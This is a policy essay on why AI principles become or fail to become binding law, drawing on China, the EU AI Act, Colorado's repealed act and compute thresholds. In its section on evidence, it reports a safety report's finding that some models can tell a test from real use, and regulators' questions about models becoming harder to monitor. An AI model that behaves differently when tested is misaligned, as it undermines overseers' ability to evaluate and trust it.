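A general law seemed close in June 2023, when the State Council announced that it would prepare a draft for the legislature. The draft was on its list of preparatory projects in 2023 and 2024, but the 2025 plan replaced it with a commitment to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI". Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025) reports that Zhang Linghan, a Beijing law professor long involved in the debate, denied that AI legislation had become less urgent. In her view, the new wording made room for a wider set of laws on data, algorithms and particular sectors, and Chinese plans often drop a bill that later passes. The Stamp Tax Law, for example, was not on every annual list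 before its enactment.

The State Council's legislative plan of 11 May 2026 lists 14 bills to send to the legislature and 28 more to prepare, and none of the 42 is an AI law. Its preface nevertheless promises to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan*. The legislature's plan, published the same day, calls for the relevant bodies to research and draft AI legislation promptly but sets no date for considering it.

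On 3 November 2026 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, again promised faster work on a "basic and comprehensive" AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). No official draft appears to be public, and the texts in circulation come from scholars. A group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023, another group followed in March 2024, and academics at Zhejiang University issued a proposal in October 2026.

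In a newspaper interview (Li, 2026, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议*), Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defended the delay in passing a comprehensive AI law. He argues that industries use AI so differently that a comprehensive law written now would rely on empty principles. He thinks China should first pass narrow rules on concrete problems, learn from court cases and local experiments, and write the general law once lawmakers understand the technology, its uses and the results of existing regulation well enough.

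His argument is reasonable, and the EU's trouble with its high-risk rules supports it. It also suits the ministries, which can already make binding rules, revise them within months and block a product that fails its assessment. A general law would give them little that they urgently need, and it would have to settle which of them is in charge. The Cyberspace Administration leads because the first rules concerned online content, and Sheehan expected that lead to weaken as regulation moved into areas such as self-driving cars and finance. Limited legislative capacity is a weaker explanation, since the legislature's standing committee adopted six new laws in 2025, including laws on atomic energy and national parks, according to its chairman's annual report, Zhao (2026), *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*.

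Without a general AI law, China relies on department rules, which can impose only small fines. A 2021 State Council notice generally caps them at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 where a violation harms people's health or financial security, which is why the chatbot rule stops at those amounts. For a company the size of ByteDance, suspension is the more serious threat. Zhi wants to move the requirements for filing, transparency and security assessment into higher-level law to give them more authority, and China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) lists this among the priorities for the next three to five years. He also identifies unclear liability among developers, providers and users as a gap. Ministries cannot close that gap well by themselves, because rules on who must compensate whom belong in a statute.

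### Whose principles became binding

China has gone furthest in turning principles into binding rules on content, labelling and security. Each area has detailed duties, an agency that checks compliance before or after launch, and public enforcement cases. These include the 2026 action against ByteDance over missing labels. In June 2025, Shanghai's internet regulator also announced formal investigations of three generative AI services that had resumed without permission after it ordered them offline for lacking safeguards or security assessments. The regulator's inspections also protected individuals. They found one website that had cloned a person's voice without consent and another that let users generate instructions for exposing other people's private information.

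China's binding rules on fairness are mostly general. The 2022 rule forbids "unreasonable" price discrimination and the generative AI rule requires measures against bias, but neither requires a company to measure whether its system treats groups differently. Nine of the 31 risks in TC260's test concern discrimination. The test treats discrimination as a type of forbidden content, so it would catch a chatbot that insults an ethnic minority but miss a hiring model that ranks women lower. Regulators have also used campaigns to address fairness. In one that began in November 2024, they told platforms to stop charging loyal customers more and to ease the time pressure on delivery riders. Such campaigns can get quick results, but they end when officials move on to something else.

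Individuals can do little under the AI rules. A traveller who finds that a booking app charges her more than a new customer for the same room can ask for an explanation, turn off the recommendations and complain to the platform or the regulator, but the AI rules give her no claim for damages. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 also forbids unreasonable price differences based on automated decisions. Under that law, a company that harms her by misusing her data must pay compensation unless it can prove that it was not at fault. In China, as in the EU, a general privacy statute gives people stronger remedies than the AI-specific rules do.

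The Party's priorities explain much of this order. Sheehan ranks control of information as the overriding aim of the rules he studied, ahead of AI's social effects and China's ambition to lead in the technology. He also argues that the rules matter even though the Party can ignore them, because companies have had to redesign their products to comply. Ordinary people have gained precise protections where public anger or concern for children aligned with the Party's interest in social stability, as with delivery riders and young users of companion chatbots. Principles that would have let individuals bring their own claims, or would have limited the state, had the weakest case for becoming binding rules. The five rules in the table regulate services that companies and other organisations offer to the public, and place no comparable limits on police use of AI.

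## Are the principles too vague to be written as law?

One common explanation for why AI principles so rarely become law is their vague wording. Nobody can reliably obey or enforce a statute that merely tells companies to be "fair" or "trustworthy". In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the Oxford philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued that such words are too abstract to guide conduct, and that broad agreement on them hides political and moral disagreement. Medicine also relies on broad principles, but doctors share a basic aim, the patient's health, and answer to licensing bodies and courts. AI developers had no comparable shared aim or accountability.

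The legal form of the argument rests on fair notice, the requirement that people be able to find out in advance what the law forbids. American courts can strike down a statute as "void for vagueness" if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it lets officials enforce it as they please. EU law has a similar principle of legal certainty. American courts are more lenient with vague business regulations than with vague criminal laws, partly because companies can get advice before they act.

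Drafters of an AI law have to decide which systems it covers and what it requires of the people responsible for them. Defining the systems has proved much easier than defining the requirements.

### Defining AI

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI by a list of techniques that included statistical methods, and critics complained that it would class ordinary data analysis as AI. Parliament and the Council preferred the OECD's approach, which describes what a system does. The OECD updated its own definition in November 2023, while they were finishing the Act. The Act and the OECD definition now both describe a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) uses almost the same words, and Schwab and colleagues note that the Council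 of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does too.

The important word is "infers". A spreadsheet that adds up applicants' exam marks by a fixed formula does not infer, while a program that has learned from past hiring which CVs to favour does. Older statistical methods fall between the two. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines place some uses of logistic regression outside the definition, which is awkward because lenders have long used it to build credit scores, and credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list.

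A law can avoid having to define AI. Colorado's 2026 act covers any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to help make a decision about someone, whether or not it counts as AI. The act excludes a list of everyday tools, including calculators, spell-checkers, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning.

### Numbers in place of a definition

General-purpose models are harder to describe. The EU AI Act defines one as a model that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, without specifying how wide. The Commission's 2025 guidelines therefore generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video.

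Legislators in the EU and California both use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed in training, to identify the most capable models. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk, though its developer can contest this and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall under the EU's strictest duties for models but outside California's law.

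These thresholds are precise, but they measure capability and danger only indirectly:

- Training becomes more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁵ model with a tenth of the compute in a little over two years.
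- Smaller models can already come close to larger ones. By Epoch's estimate, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, well under the EU line. The reasoning model that DeepSeek built on it in January 2025 competed with the best American systems of the time on many tests.
- Developers can improve a model without much more training, for example by letting it work longer on each question or by teaching it with a stronger model's answers.
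- A small model trained only on biological data could be more dangerous in the wrong hands than a large one that writes advertisements.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) defend compute as a first filter because developers can estimate it before training starts, and argue that regulators should then look more closely at the models it catches. That seems right, and the EU's power to designate smaller models fits the approach. A compute threshold is precise enough that any developer can tell whether its model exceeds it, and the threshold's weaknesses come from that precision.

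### Binding rules without definitions

Schwab and colleagues found that most binding rules on general-purpose AI impose duties without defining it. Of the 101 instruments they collected, 42 define general-purpose AI or a type of it, including nearly half of the non-binding texts but only five of the 20 binding ones. Those five are the EU AI Act, South Korea's Framework Act and the decree that implements it, an Australian online safety standard, and a resolution on the use of AI in Brazil's courts.

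The study concludes that governments are most precise about general-purpose AI "exactly where precision carries the least consequence". That is a fair criticism of the drafting, but fifteen instruments became binding anyway, which weakens the claim that vagueness keeps principles out of law. Many of them restrict a particular use or output. A ban on sharing fake intimate images, for example, has to define the images but applies whatever kind of model produced them.

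A duty to test a model before release does need a definition, since a company has to know whether it must do the testing. The EU, which imposes such a duty on developers of the most capable models, has a definition, as does South Korea, which requires AI companies to assess and manage risks. Most definitions elsewhere would not tell a company whether the duty applied to it. Of the 52 that Schwab and colleagues collected, 18 define generative AI only by what it produces. Half describe a model and four describe a system built on a model, while many of the rest leave it unclear whether a rule is for the company that trained the model or the one that built a product with it. Better drafting could fix that fairly easily.

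### What "no discrimination" leaves open

Defining the duty is harder. Suppose a bank uses a test to predict which loan applicants will default, and refuses those it flags. Groups A and B have 100 applicants each. In group A, 50 would really default, and in group B, 20 would. (The rates are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.)

In both groups, 80% of the people the test flags would default (its precision), and the test flags 80% of those who would default (its recall). By these measures it treats the groups identically.

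| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay | 50 | 80 |
| Correctly refused | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly refused | 10 | 4 |
| False-positive rate: share of reliable applicants refused | 20% | 5% |

A reliable applicant in group A is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B. This follows from the definitions. Let *p* be the share of a group that would default and *N* the group's size.

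1. The test correctly refuses recall × *p* × *N* people.
2. For each correct refusal there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones. At 80% precision, that is one wrong refusal for every four correct ones.
3. The group has (1 − *p*) × *N* reliable applicants. Dividing the wrong refusals by that number gives the false-positive rate:

**FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall**

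The false-positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. When precision and recall are equal across the groups, only the default rate *p* can differ, so the false-positive rates must differ too unless the groups default equally often or the test never refuses anyone wrongly.

If a law required equal false-positive rates, the bank could comply by wrongly refusing 12 more people in group B, which would help nobody in group A. It could instead refuse fewer people in group A, but at the same precision, a 5% false-positive rate there would let it catch only 10 of the 50 who would default. A better test for group A would be preferable, but the bank may not have the data to build one. The current test would also fail a third idea of fairness, equal approval rates, because it approves 50% of group A and 80% of group B.

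This conflict arose in practice over COMPAS, a tool courts used to predict reoffending. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Its maker replied that a high score was equally reliable for both groups. The formula above, which the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the following year in a paper on such tools, shows how both sides could be right. Darapaneni and colleagues list six definitions of fairness in their textbook.

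A principle of "no discrimination" does not specify which of these measures should be equal. The choice determines whether the test's mistakes hurt the bank, reliable people in group A or reliable people in group B. Statistics cannot determine the right choice, and the default rates may reflect past unfairness, for instance if group A was long offered worse loans.

Lawmakers can make the choice, though. New York City's rules for auditing hiring tools require the auditor to compare selection rates between groups and report the ratio. The same calculation for the bank's test gives 50% divided by 80%, or about 0.63. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 in hiring as evidence of adverse impact. The city specifies exactly what to calculate but sets no minimum ratio, so the duty it imposes is modest.

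### Colorado's change of wording

Colorado's 2024 act, which the state repealed before it took effect, defined "algorithmic discrimination" as an "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of age, race, sex, disability or another protected trait. The word "unlawful" tied the duty to existing discrimination law, but the definition did not specify how to measure an impact. The act did not define "reasonable care" either, but courts would have presumed that a company had taken it if the company carried out the act's specific duties, such as impact assessments and notices, unless the state rebutted that presumption.

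xAI argued in its lawsuit that the act was unconstitutionally vague. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the company objected to "algorithmic discrimination", "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "reasonable care", among other terms. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and xAI claimed that its "vagueness invites arbitrary enforcement", as Mealey's reported in *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*. The claim looks weak for the terms that the act defined at length, and the presumption answers much of the complaint about reasonable care. xAI had a better point about "historical discrimination". The act exempted AI used to widen a pool of applicants in order to redress such discrimination, but never defined it. The legislature replaced the act before any court ruled on these claims.

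The Justice Department attacked the same exemption for a different reason, objecting that the act allowed discriminatory algorithms if their purpose was to advance diversity. The department understood the clause but disagreed with it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *A Bill for an Act*, an amending bill that never became law, would have narrowed the definition of algorithmic discrimination to violations of existing anti-discrimination law. Employers and banks already had to obey that law, so the change would have removed most of the uncertainty about what the term covered. The legislature eventually dropped the concept instead.

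| 2024 wording | 2026 wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "High-risk" AI system: makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one | "Covered ADMT" (automated decision-making technology): materially influences a consequential decision | Coverage no longer depends on the definition of AI |
| "Substantial factor": helps to make the decision and could alter the outcome | "Materially influence": is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome | A possible effect on the outcome is no longer enough |
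| "Algorithmic discrimination", with a duty of reasonable care to prevent it | No equivalent | Duties of notice, explanation, correction and human review remain |

The new wording is not obviously clearer. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, describes "a complex web of cross-referencing and overlapping definitions" whose scope may need rules or lawsuits to settle. The act allows but does not require the attorney general to clarify "materially influence", although Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) describes this as an obligation. In August 2026 his department, the Colorado Department of Law, asked the public to choose between two standards in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

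Under both standards, a score is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw it and the decision agreed with it, but the standards differ on how an employer can rebut that presumption. Suppose a manager sees that a program has given an applicant a low score, then reads her application, interviews her and rejects her. One standard excludes only factors with a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" effect. Giving the interview more weight would not by itself make the score trivial, so the applicant would probably be entitled to an explanation. The other standard excludes any factor that is not "a substantial factor", the phrase the legislature had just removed. A manager who had the knowledge and authority to decide, and who had weighed substantial other evidence, could probably rebut the presumption, and the applicant would not be entitled to an explanation.

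That second version resembles California's rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day, 1 January 2027. They cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A system is outside them if a person knows how to interpret its output, considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, urged Colorado to move toward California because "non-de minimis factor" was a much lower threshold. Crenshaw, for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked in October for a narrower presumption. These two proposals would mainly reduce the number of decisions the act covers, though some of the industry's comments ask for clarity.

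### Older laws with vague standards

Other important principles have become law despite their vague wording. Negligence depends on whether someone took reasonable care, and judges have applied that test to railways, cars and medicines without a new statute for each. The US Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to the Sherman Act's criminal penalties in 1913.

American law against unfair business practices became more precise over eight decades. In 1914 Congress banned "unfair methods of competition" and deliberately left the Federal Trade Commission and the courts to work out which methods were unfair. It added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in 1938. In 1994 it finally put a test in the statute, under which a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. In 2023 the commission used this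 law against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for security surveillance for five years.

Discrimination law developed in the same way. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 did not define "discriminate". In 1971, in a case Black workers brought against the Duke Power Company, the Supreme Court held that a hiring test could be illegal because of its effects, even if the employer meant no harm. Congress wrote that rule into the statute in 1991.

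The word "fair" can also be binding. The GDPR requires organisations to process personal data "fairly", and in 2023 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €345 million, partly because its design unfairly steered children toward public settings.

Courts can clarify a vague standard, however, only if cases reach them. Workers could sue under the Civil Rights Act, but Colorado's 2024 act gave individuals no right to sue, and few applicants would have known that an algorithm had harmed them. "Reasonable care" might have stayed unclear for years while companies paid lawyers to interpret it. But the act let the attorney general write rules, and his department's detailed work on "materially influence" suggests that he could have clarified "reasonable care" too.

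### Cause or excuse?

Vagueness does not seem to be the main obstacle, because some vague principles have become law. China enforces "socialist core values", and the EU enacted a duty to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, although the technical standards that should explain it are late. California passed SB 53 without defining how much risk is too much. Precision may still help, since the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot is easy to state and has spread widely, while fairness has made less progress.

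Vague wording often helps a bill pass, since each side can hope that courts or regulators will later interpret it in their favor. It becomes an obstacle when one side distrusts whoever will interpret it, as xAI distrusted Colorado's attorney general, or when companies must comply long before anyone has interpreted it. Colorado had the second problem too, and it probably made the 2024 act harder to defend.

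Disagreement explains more of what happened in Colorado than vagueness does. Taft describes the new act as a compromise between people who wanted more consumer protection and people worried about costs. According to Route Fifty's *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law* (2026), the governor's 18-member working group agreed unanimously on its proposal. The proposal included duties to notify people and review decisions but left out the duty to prevent discrimination.

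Mittelstadt's point about hidden disagreement is therefore stronger than his point about abstract words. A precise fairness rule would force legislators to decide openly who should be harmed by a test's mistakes, and many would rather not. People can also keep arguing over a rule after its meaning is settled. American courts had been applying disparate impact for more than fifty years when President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority.

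## Does technical uncertainty hold back binding rules?

Lawmakers can agree on what they want from AI without knowing how to require it. Engineers have no settled test for whether a hiring program is accurate enough or a chatbot safe enough to release, and a test that works on this year's systems may fail on next year's. In the EU, this uncertainty has delayed some duties and loosened others. It has had less influence on whether lawmakers adopt rules at all.

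### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Technology tends to change faster than legislatures can respond, which is known as the pacing problem. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave this as one reason soft law would have to fill the gap. He added that AI cuts across industries and agencies, and that no existing regulator had authority over many of its risks, such as biased algorithms. The British House of Lords had taken a similar view in 2018, rejecting general AI legislation as inappropriate "at this stage".

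Marchant expected no comprehensive regulation of AI for some time, barring a disaster. The European Commission proposed the AI Act 27 months later, though no disaster had prompted it. But nearly eight years after he wrote, most of the Act's high-risk duties still do not apply, so his point about speed has held up better than his forecast.

Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), also by Marchant, offers nanotechnology as a precedent. He writes that some people had insisted 15 years earlier that only hard law could govern it, and that the United States still had no binding rule specific to it. That overstates the case, because in 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency, which did not know enough to set limits, instead ordered companies to report the nanoscale materials they made, how much, for what uses, and any health data they had.

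David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is young, people can easily change its course but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the 1900s, which thought the worst effect of cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

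A faster legislature would solve the pacing problem but not the Collingridge dilemma, because it would act sooner without knowing more about the technology's effects. If the EU had finished the AI Act in early 2022, the Act would probably have had no real rules for systems like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, and a statute that takes three years to negotiate is a poor fit for that advice.

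### Why the EU's standards were late

The AI Act sets out the duties for high-risk systems in broad terms and leaves the detail to harmonised standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards bodies, to write standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The standards were due in April 2025, but in September 2024 the two bodies reported significant delays.

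The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks away, because the subject was "technically complex and novel". CEN and CENELEC had told Euronews (2025) in April that the work would run into 2026, so the new deadline was unrealistic from the start.

CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286, in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, it gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission listed it in the Official Journal. The other standards were still in preparation that month. EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning how a company organises, documents and controls its work on AI. It is probably the standard that depends least on unsettled science, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that it "changes everything".

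Committees that work by consensus are slow. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's scientists, reports that committee experts often struggled to agree on which new documents to write and what each should cover. In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted emergency measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft could skip its final formal vote if the public consultation went well. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

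The lack of tests is a deeper problem. An engineer can test a lift cable by loading it until it breaks, but there is no comparable test of whether a program that ranks job applicants picks the people who would do the job well. The employer sees how the people it hired perform but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done, so nobody can count the good ones the program missed.

The Joint Research Centre accepts that standards may not be able to set accuracy thresholds or prescribe how to measure robustness for every high-risk system. It wants them to set out how companies should choose and justify a measure. The Commission's checklist for approving standards, however, calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Drafters have trouble satisfying both. Officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and a year later the European Commission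 told the European Ombudsman that one of the main faults was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

Bias is harder still. *Standardised bias?*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, describes it as a highly contested concept even in technical fields. A committee cannot choose between competing measures of fairness on technical grounds.

Engineers also had to translate legal duties into technical terms, which would have taken time even with a mature technology. An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed in 2023, but the Commission judged it unsuitable because it treats risk differently. Existing international standards mostly protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, while the Act protects the people whom AI affects. If a screening program wrongly rejects a few disabled applicants, the employer may lose almost nothing and rate the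 risk as low, even though each applicant has lost the chance of a job.

The Act's text was also still changing when the Commission made its first request, because Parliament and the Council were negotiating the bill. The Commission revised the request to match the final law only in June 2025, almost a year after the Act entered into force.

Because these standards have legal effects, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that private bodies were writing them behind closed doors. In November, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration but suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness.

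### From late standards to a late law

The Commission first proposed to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the standards. Duties for listed uses such as hiring would have begun six months after the Commission found that adequate tools existed, and duties for AI in regulated products a year after that finding, according to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*. Parliament and the Council replaced this trigger with fixed dates.

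The standards were a real reason for the delay, but the EU had other options. Harmonised standards are voluntary, and for most of the listed uses, the Act lets a provider assess its own system whether or not a standard exists. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation began to apply in May 2021, about seven weeks before the Commission listed the first harmonised standards under it. Manufacturers could, however, fall back on older standards and certificates. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to do so, but might issue guidance.

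Companies still had a fair complaint, because without standards a small firm would have had to guess what an "appropriate" level of accuracy meant and risk a fine if it guessed wrong. *Making digital regulation work*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a study based on interviews with 23 European AI providers. The study found the timetable unrealistic for most organisations even once the standards were final. The German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, which is linked to a venture capital firm, produced the study, so it reflects the industry's view.

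The problem may return in 2027. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several standards are now not due until April 2027, which would leave companies about eight months before the first postponed duties begin. The Commission is drafting interim guidelines in case the standards are late again.

The other official reason for the delay, the slow naming of national authorities, had nothing to do with science.

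### The Code of Practice as a stand-in

The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament. It relies instead on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

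The Code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are binding under the Act. A developer can use the Code to show that it complies with them. One that does not sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Code therefore falls between ordinary soft law and a harmonised standard.

Harmonised standards give developers a presumption of compliance that the Code does not. If a developer followed a harmonised standard for testing models, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, would have to presume that the developer had met the duties the standard covers unless it had grounds to overturn that presumption. A developer that followed the Code instead could offer this as evidence, and the Commission would have to take the developer's commitments into account when setting a fine. But the AI Office could still decide that the tests were too weak without first overturning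 a presumption.

The Act reserves the presumption for harmonised standards, probably because they pass through more checks. The Commission requests each one from a recognised body, assesses the result and lists it in the Official Journal. Parliament or a member state can then formally object. The Code went through a shorter process, in which the Commission and a board of national representatives assessed it as adequate.

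The original Act also let the Commission approve a code through a binding legal act that gave it general validity across the EU. The 2026 amendment removed that power. The EU explained in the preamble that codes have "limited legal effect", so such approval was not strictly necessary. The change closed one route by which the Code itself could have become binding.

The Code sets exact requirements only where they don't depend on the science. Signatories must report a serious incident within a fixed time, from two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. They must also assess risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, but each company defines the level of risk it will accept and must justify its choice.

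The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026. In November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened recently, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. An open letter from three research and advocacy groups urged the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

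### Which duties need settled science?

The AI Act's timetable provides a rough test of whether uncertainty determines when a duty can apply. If it does, the duties that require the most scientific knowledge should have taken effect last.

| Duty | What a company has to know | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI | Whether its product is a chatbot | August 2026, as planned |
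| Mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | How to make a mark that survives editing | August 2026 for new systems, December 2026 for existing ones |
| Report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | That harm occurred and the model may have contributed | August 2025, as planned |
| Test those models for systemic risks | How to find dangerous abilities, with no settled method | August 2025, as planned |
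| Make high-risk systems accurate and robust | Which measures and thresholds suit the system | December 2027 or August 2028, after postponement |

The duty to disclose chatbots fits the explanation well. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported that banks gained extra time for their high-risk systems but still had to tell customers about chatbots from August. Marking content is technically harder, and the deadline for existing systems to do so was postponed.

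The duty to test the most capable models does not fit the idea that technical uncertainty holds back binding rules. The science behind it is at least as unsettled as anything in the high-risk chapter, yet it was not postponed. This is probably because it applies to a handful of large developers whose own safety researchers can choose a method and defend it, whereas the high-risk duties cover thousands of firms, many of which have never employed an AI researcher.

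Incident reporting requires little scientific knowledge, since a company has to describe what happened but not prove why. For high-risk systems, the Act requires a report even when a causal link is only reasonably likely. By Schwab and colleagues' count, reporting provisions are binding much more often than provisions on evaluating models, which suggests that uncertainty does affect which rules become binding. But reporting provisions of any kind are rare, and uncertainty cannot explain why so few governments have written one.

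China's regulators faced the same uncertainty about generative AI and issued a binding rule within nine months of ChatGPT's release. The technical test, which has a pass mark of 90% on 1,000 questions, came six months after the rule took effect. If the questions are a random sample, a model with a true pass rate of 90% would score between about 88% and 92% in 19 samples out of 20.

The score is therefore fairly precise for questions like those in the test bank, but much less informative about how the model responds to users who try to trick it. The regulator could accept this weakness because it decides which answers are acceptable, does not need a consensus among companies and consumer groups, and can revise the test when it likes. In a way, China followed Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct, though the people and companies affected have little power to correct them.

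### How much evidence should lawmakers demand?

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio chaired for a group of about 30 governments, says lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may impose rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. The second edition, in February 2026, added that testing models before release had become harder because some models can tell a test from real use. Lawmakers who wait for settled tests may therefore not get them.

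In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against drastic measures based on speculative risks. They say that restricting powerful models to a few companies, for example, would concentrate power and leave society less able to adapt if the fears proved wrong. But they want governments to treat gathering evidence as a goal in itself.

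*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues that demanding strong evidence before any rule leads to neglect of risks that are new, diffuse or hard to measure. AI companies also control much of the evidence. The paper notes that tobacco and fossil fuel companies once used calls for more research to delay regulation. It lists 15 policies that would produce evidence, such as requiring developers to document their systems and report incidents, and finds that seven major jurisdictions, including the EU, China and the United States, could all do more to pursue such policies.

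In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues take a position between these two. They support tying policy to evidence but want policy to help produce that evidence faster, for instance through disclosure of safety practices and legal protection for outside researchers.

These writers disagree most about rules that restrict what developers may build or release, and much less about rules that make them disclose information. Casper and his co-authors have the better argument on disclosure, because a legislature that demands proof of harm but doesn't require reporting makes that proof harder to get. Their argument is weaker for bans and strict safety thresholds, where a wrong rule can do real damage. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic show the value of early disclosure rules, because it could ask them under a law that predated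 the incidents.

Technical uncertainty explains the form of many AI rules well. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish their own safety thresholds because no legislator could name the right ones, and China's rule on generative AI requires companies to make an effort because none could guarantee results. Uncertainty also explains part of the EU's delay. It does not explain the absence of rules well, because a government that knows little about a technology can still require companies to provide information about it. Colorado's 2024 act would have required annual assessments and discrimination reports without the state having to settle the science first, but the legislature still dropped those requirements.

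## How much does industry lobbying explain?

Companies lobby heavily on AI rules, and parts of several laws have ended up close to what they asked for. That alone does not show that lobbying caused the result, because officials may already have agreed with the companies or may have responded to pressure from others. Lobbying seems to better explain why particular duties became looser than whether a law passes.

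Evidence about lobbying can concern access, text or effect. Suppose a banking association meets a minister ten times, asks for an exemption and gets it. The minister's diary is evidence of access, meaning the association had the chance to persuade. A clause that matches the association's request is evidence about the text, and suggests whose idea became law. But if the ministry had drafted the exemption before the first meeting, the lobbying had no effect. To establish an effect, researchers have to work out what would have happened without the lobbying, which they cannot observe.

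### Who gets the meetings

The best-known figures on access to EU lawmakers come from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). The group campaigns for tighter limits on corporate lobbying, but it relied on public records that anyone can check. Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI between January and 12 October 2023. Of these, 185 (67%) were with companies and trade associations, and only about one in ten was with civil society groups. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 (87%) were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

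In its press release, Corporate Europe Observatory rounds the shares down to 66% and 86% and says the parliamentary meetings were about the AI Act. But the researchers counted any meeting whose listed subject mentioned AI, so some were probably about other matters. They also missed some meetings, because for most of 2023 only members with a formal role, such as lead negotiators on a bill, had to publish theirs.

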